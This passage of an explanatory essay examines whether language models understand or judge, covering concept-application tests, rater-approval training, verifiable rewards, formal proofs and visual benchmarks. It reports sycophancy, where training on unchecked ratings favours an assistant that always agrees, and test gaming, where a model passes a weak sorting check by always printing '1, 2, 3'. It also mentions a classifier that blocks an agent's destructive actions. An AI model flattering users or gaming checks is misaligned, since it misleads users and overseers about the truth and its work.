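Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an instance of that concept. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The table shows all the scores, converted to ordinary error rates, for two models that DeepSeek made from the same base model: R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and V3, which doesn't.

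| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | All models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifies examples | 28.5% | 23.5% | 27.5% |
| Fails to generate an example | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| Fails to edit an example | 36% | 52% | 40% |
| Contradicts itself about its own example | 6.5% | 2% | 11% |
| Grades its own answer unexpectedly | 19% | 25% | 31% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, points out that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a gap between defining and using a concept isn't obviously unique to models. (The post also wrongly halves the paper's rates for generating and editing, which the paper had not doubled.) Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that the tasks are simply difficult by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would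 not make. These examples show that some failures are strange, but not how many people would fail the same questions.

Nobody appears to have published results from repeating this experiment on models from 2026, which are far more capable, so the rates may not apply to current systems. *TempoBench* (2025) found roughly the opposite gap. Leading models were 75% to 96% accurate at carrying out the steps of a process but worse at identifying which conditions had caused a result. On one version of that task, models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the relevant conditions, but only about 48% of the conditions they named were relevant.

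### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge when tired, distracted or short of memory. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar. Gilestro makes a similar point about early models' failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The word may reach a model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. People can't instantly multiply 347 by 892, but nobody takes this to mean that they don't understand multiplication.

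The potemkin framework does not make this distinction. It treats every answer as the output of an interpretation, so a single slip after a correct definition makes f differ from f\*. In one of the paper's examples, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. It then disagreed with that answer when grading it. Most likely it lost count of the generations, as people often do.

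But anyone could excuse any failure as a matter of performance, so the excuse is useful only if it identifies an obstacle and predicts that removing it will help. If tokens are why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", it should do better when someone puts spaces between them. Tokens might also hide the sounds that a model needs for rhymes, but they don't explain mistakes in game theory. If the obstacle is too little time to think, R1 should do better than V3. R1 was better at classifying examples and more consistent about its own, but it was no better at generating them and worse at editing them. Lack of time therefore explains at most some of the failures.

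Misapplying a concept doesn't rule out judgment. A person who can define a sonnet but mistakes another poem for one has still made a judgment about that poem. The potemkin errors are mainly evidence against a model's grasp of the concept. The self-contradictions are more relevant to whether it takes a stance, since a model that offers an example and then rejects it may have had no settled view. GPT-4o did this about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini only about 1.5%, so next-token training doesn't make such instability inevitable.

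### Changing the evidence but not the style

Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend testing whether a model's conclusions survive when familiar correlations break, whether they change when the relevant facts change, and whether the model withholds a verdict when it should. Researchers could redesign the news experiment along these lines by inventing the outlets, so that no model could have learned their reputations in training, and supplying documents that confirm or contradict the outlets' stories. Some outlets would publish false stories in sober prose, and others true stories in shrill prose. Political leaning would vary independently of accuracy and tone. Many different people and several models would rate the same outlets, and all could answer "can't tell".

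The researchers would then replace one decisive document and change nothing else. In a control version, they would replace an irrelevant document instead. If replacing the decisive document reversed 70% of a model's verdicts and replacing the irrelevant one reversed 5%, the model would be responding to evidence. A model that only reproduced the verdict people usually give to sites written in that style would hardly change its verdicts in either version. Giving people the same test would show whether they do any better.

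Such a model might still be predicting what a careful reader would conclude, without accepting the conclusion. To test this, the researchers could ask it to write as a loyal fan of the outlet and examine its activations, perhaps starting with the valence-assent axis. If an internal state still reflected the documents while the text praised the outlet, and the model later avoided that outlet when choosing sources for a report, that state would be functioning as a verdict. If the state changed with the role, or had no effect on the later choice, the case for imitation would be stronger.

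It is unclear whether Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept the first result as evidence of judgment. They hold that epistemia comes from the architecture and persists when a model's outputs are accurate and well calibrated. If that is true by definition, the tests they recommend can't count against it. If it is a claim about what goes on inside models, they need to say which internal mechanism would count as evaluating a claim, so that researchers can look for it.

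## What checkable rewards, tools and perception add to text prediction

Developers have graded most of today's assistants on something other than matching text, and many can search for documents, run code and take in pictures while they work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that tools bring a model any closer to knowledge, but a rater's approval, a test result and a photograph each connect an assistant to a different part of the world.

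### Old corrections and new errors

Reynolds compares such additions by asking how an error could be detected and change the answer. Each "arrangement" in the comparison is a language model together with any records, instruments, checkers or reviewers that can affect its output on a given task. An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can change what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

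A model can inherit some answerability to the facts from past corrections to the text it was trained on. Suppose a surveyor found in 1950 that atlases gave the wrong height for a mountain, and later books printed the right one. A model trained on those books will tend to give the right height too. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and it exists only if the people who corrected the text were trying to get the facts right. Editors of propaganda also correct their writers, but for straying from the party line, so a model doesn't gain this answerability from their corrections.

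If a landslide took ten metres off the mountain last week, the surveyor's measurement no longer gives its height. What the model says is answerable to the current height only if the model can get information about the change, for example by searching this week's news. Once its training has finished, a model can't get that information on its own.

People often judge without a live route. The man who read at breakfast that the bridge was closed won't notice when it reopens, but he has still judged that it is closed. Live routes matter to the sceptic's argument because judging also requires a tendency to give up a claim on finding it false, and someone with no access to any sign of error could never exercise that tendency.

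### A lead measurement

Reynolds gives the example sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A text-only assistant might write it in a report because numbers like that are common in such reports. Another assistant might copy the same number from an instrument that a laboratory checks regularly. Suppose this instrument has drifted and reads 3.9 mg for a reference sample containing 5.0 mg. It is showing 78% of the true amount, so the sample contains 3.2/0.78, or about 4.1 mg.

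Reynolds calls the capacity to detect and repair a new error "corrective control" and lists five features that it requires.

| Feature | What it requires | Number written from textual pattern | Number read from the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | Differences in the sample can reach the arrangement | No, the report would be the same for any sample | Yes, more lead gives a higher reading |
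| Detectability | The arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard | No | Yes, the reference sample reads 3.9 and not 5.0 |
| Independence | The check doesn't just repeat the original error | No, asking the model again draws on the same patterns | Yes, if another laboratory prepared the reference sample |
| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | No | Yes, it points to an instrument reading 22% low |
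| Effective uptake | The arrangement can make a timely change for the better | No | Yes, if staff recalibrate and repeat the test |

The sentence means the same in both cases, and it would be true in both if the sample happened to contain 3.2 mg. The five features have to form a connected path, so a single gap prevents correction. If the staff always ignored the reference reading, the laboratory would keep reporting 3.2.

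The model and the instrument correct the figure together, so the correction is limited evidence about the model itself. A printer wired to the instrument would report the corrected figure as reliably as an assistant would, and nobody thinks the printer judges anything about lead. An assistant that found the discrepancy in the calibration log and withdrew its own figure would provide stronger evidence of judgment.

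Reynolds predicts that each addition will help mainly with tasks that need what it supplies. One proposed experiment uses two kinds of medical questions: those that published guidelines answer and those that need a current measurement of the patient. Document search should help mostly with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against Reynolds's distinctions.

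These predictions are largely untested. Reynolds has tried the method of analysis only on simulated data, which can't confirm a claim about real systems. Reynolds also concedes that a simpler theory, that additions help by supplying relevant information, predicts the same result for the medical questions. A more demanding test would compare two equally accurate checkers with the same information, one from the same family of models as the assistant and one trained separately. Reynolds expects the checker less likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes to correct more of them. For now, the framework is more useful for working out what to ask about an addition than for predicting how much it will help.

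### What raters approve of

Training on human preference ratings gives a model information about what people think of its answers. Lin explains that this training adjusts the same connections that store the model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a filter that can be removed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can give the model's internal states the function of tracking the world, but that depends on raters checking the facts.

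An invented example shows what can go wrong when raters don't check answers. Suppose users state an opinion with each question and are right 70% of the time. Raters who don't check approve 80% of answers that agree with the user and 20% of those that disagree. Raters who do check approve 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. The table shows how often each group would approve the answers of two possible assistants.

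| Raters | Assistant that always agrees | Assistant that agrees only when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Don't check | 80% | 62% |
| Check | 66% | 90% |

Training on the first group's ratings would favour the assistant that always agrees. Reynolds describes this habit, known as sycophancy, as accurate tracking of the wrong target. A model can become very sensitive to what raters like, which is also a fact about the world, while its statements about everything else get worse. Reynolds cites a 2026 paper by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia on how training from human feedback amplifies sycophancy.

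This makes it harder to find judgment in an assistant's retractions. The training rewards the assistant for backing down as a persuaded person would, whether or not the user had any evidence. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call that indifference to truth. Reynolds blames a missing connection to the facts, a diagnosis that has the advantage of suggesting a remedy, since developers can give raters a way to check answers more easily than they can improve a model's attitude.

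### Rewards from a checker

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a proof checker. If the task is to multiply 347 by 892, a program compares the model's answer with 309,524, and training raises the probability of attempts that match. The reward would be the same even if everyone on the internet had written a different answer. Verifiable rewards are therefore the clearest exception to the sceptic's premise that training only rewards matching what people have written.

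All five features of corrective control can be present during such training, but the check itself may be poor. If the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that always prints "1, 2, 3" will pass. The model then learns to pass the test rather than to sort, much as it might learn to satisfy an inattentive rater.

Even with a good check, correction stops when training ends. Reynolds counts the result as derivative answerability, but of a better kind than training on approval usually produces, because the standard for correction was independent of anyone's opinion. A model trained in arithmetic may add up a shop's takings correctly, but it can't detect that somebody mistyped one of the figures.

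Verifiable rewards may also affect the stance that judgment requires. When a model works through a problem at length, correcting a mistake and starting again can earn it a reward that it would otherwise miss. Training can therefore favour dropping a step that turns out to be wrong, which is close to what the sceptic's second premise requires. This effect is plausible for tasks that a program can check. But no such program exists for many ordinary judgments, such as that a bridge is closed, and a habit learned from arithmetic might not carry over to them.

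### Records, programs and actions

An assistant that searches for documents before answering can look up current records. Reynolds describes three ways this can fail, all of which could happen to our driver. An out-of-date index might return last month's notice that the bridge was open. The software might cut a notice in two and pass on "The bridge is closed" without "to vehicles over 7.5 tonnes". Or the search might find a bridge of the same name in another county. In each case the assistant has searched, but the model never received the record the driver needed.

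When search works, the assistant is in roughly the same position as the man with the newspaper, which was good enough for him to judge. Reynolds expects search to help particularly with quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, because training on text preserves their general pattern better than their details.

Running code provides closer contact with what the text is about, because the program is in the computer. An assistant that writes a function, runs it and reads the error message gets information that Bender and Koller's system lacked, since that system learned from Java programs but never saw them run. Lin points out that the software feeds such results into the model's next prompt, creating a closed loop, although the model still predicts one token after another.

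Actions outside the computer can provide the same kind of correction. A robot that breaks a glass gets immediate evidence of what it did wrong, whereas a chatbot may get only a poor rating much later. If our assistant were steering a car and hit a barrier, the collision would be evidence of a mistake regardless of what its users thought.

It also matters which part of the system catches the error. Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic that passes each proposed action to a separate classifier, which blocks actions it rates as irreversible or destructive. The classifier can stop a mistake that the agent did not detect, which makes the system safer but is no evidence that the agent itself gave anything up. No one reported measuring whether the classifier tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent.

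### Proving a theorem

Mathematics needs separate treatment because nobody perceives a number. Reynolds accepts that proof and formal checking can correct errors without access to the physical world. The extra senses that critics want models to have for understanding bridges would therefore seem to add little in mathematics, and a model's proofs are a good test of whether it can grasp something through structure alone.

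The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, with 2 + 1 counting as 0, and the rules are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1. The values x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfy all three. If the last rule is instead x = z, at most two can hold. It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold at once, because each value of x determines the others. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints can be extremely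 hard even if a poor approximation will do.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In November, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several results without one had been wrong.

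Some mathematicians would deny that such a proof shows any grasp of what the theorem is about. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that a formal system can verify syntax but not meaning, and that a system can produce proofs without any view of how mathematical objects are connected. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that a simple program could go through every possible proof in a fixed formal system and would eventually find a proof of a given statement if one existed. That program would understand nothing, so proving a theorem isn't enough to show understanding.

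The comparison with exhaustive search can also support the opposite answer, because exhaustive search is usually far too slow to find a proof. If each of 100 steps offered only ten choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs. A system that finds the right one must choose its steps well, and it is hard to see how it could do that without keeping track of how the objects in the proof are related. The system also didn't simply find this proof in the literature. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes the proof's central construction as "a completely new bizarre code".

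Grasping mathematical objects may mostly require tracking those relations, as Evans's example of the number three suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics* (2026) argues that as mathematicians came to define objects by their internal structure, exploring that structure became harder to distinguish from understanding it, though the paper does not credit AI with human understanding. The mirror-world argument is also much weaker here. If we swap the imaginary number i with −i throughout the theory of complex numbers, every theorem remains true. Nothing in the theory determines which is which, yet nobody concludes from this that mathematicians have no grasp of complex numbers.

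Moshkovitz's comments support both sides. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with unclear passages and irrelevant citations. We would expect someone who understood the idea to explain it better. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the guarantees that one component of the proof should satisfy, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. How much each observation matters depends partly on what understanding is. An essay in Boston Review lists several philosophers' accounts, including reconstructing a proof's underlying plan and having the abilities needed to reason successfully. Astra's answer is some evidence of understanding on the second account, and perhaps on the first.

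noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees a proof establishes the statement written in Lean's own language, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the conjecture in the title. A mistake there would produce a true theorem about the wrong thing. AI systems now do much of the work of translating mathematics into formal language. According to Quanta Magazine, experts found many errors in the formal versions of textbooks that an AI system from Meta had produced by May 2026, but were satisfied with later work by the company Axiom Math, including its formal version of an enormous theorem that classifies certain symmetries. Lean can't verify that a definition captures what mathematicians mean by it, so Axiom Math's success is better evidence of grasp than a certificate is.

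Axiom also reported 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers behind that theorem. The people who wrote those papers presumably knew what they were writing about, so formal correctness, which isn't sufficient for grasp, isn't necessary either. *Epistemic Value of Proof* makes a similar claim about what gives a proof its value. A good explanation of why the theorem is true is a separate achievement, so its absence is a weak reason to deny that the system grasped the objects in the proof.

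### Pictures and easy questions

Images seem to supply what Bender and Koller's octopus lacked, since a model trained on captioned pictures can pick out the coconut from a row of objects. Reynolds distinguishes this kind of training from giving the model a picture while it is answering. In training, the model inherits structure from pictures that other people chose and described, whereas a picture supplied during the answer provides a live perceptual route.

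The mirror planet shows why that distinction matters. A network receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers. The mirror planet's cameras are mirrored too, so each would record the same list as its counterpart on Earth. Training on either planet's captioned photographs would therefore produce the same model. Training photographs are connected to one planet only through the cameras that took them, much as words are connected to it through the people who wrote them. A camera in use, by contrast, gives the arrangement its own connection to whatever is in front of it.

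That connection is useful only if the model can take in what the camera records. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, 58% of them with images, in 136 families of one original question and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it without tools, and people answered the remaining originals correctly 91% of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that some existing model had got wrong at least once.

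Each model answered every question six times. The researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. For one family this is the product, over its four questions, of

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers out of six and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96%, but its consistency score for that family is only 5/15, or one third. The table gives the results for the five most consistent models.

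| Model | Right on a single try | Consistency, all families | Consistency, mathematics and symbols | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

A language model sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models by cause and attributed 73% of them to mistakes in visual perception. A second model gave almost the same figure. The most common problems were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. The 73% partly reflects how many questions had images, but the figures still imply that the models went wrong about twice as often on questions with images as on those without.

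Extra reasoning did little for vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency on mathematics and symbols from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Reynolds predicts this kind of selective effect, since thinking for longer can expose an inconsistency but can't supply a detail the model missed in the picture. Kelly and colleagues were studying reliability, so their result doesn't directly test Reynolds's framework.

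People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on vision and worst on mathematics and language. The researchers looked for failures, so their selection of questions exaggerates the models' weakness, and many of the pictures were AI-generated. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

These results suggest that adding images does not automatically give a model the missing grasp of what words are about. Counting keys bunched on a ring requires telling one thing apart from others by perceiving it, as Evans described, and the models tend to make mistakes on this sort of task. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of keys, and on pictures of them, may still lose track of the third key from the left.

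Images may still add something, despite these results. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and a person with poor eyesight can miscount keys and still know what a key is. Kelly and colleagues also didn't compare models trained with and without images, which we would need to measure what images contribute. Xu and colleagues' comparison of word ratings came closer, and the models trained on images did better on visual features.

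Some of the errors are more relevant to whether the models judged what was in front of them. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Such inconsistency may be a sign of guessing, as it probably would be in a person who gave three different counts of the mugs in one picture.
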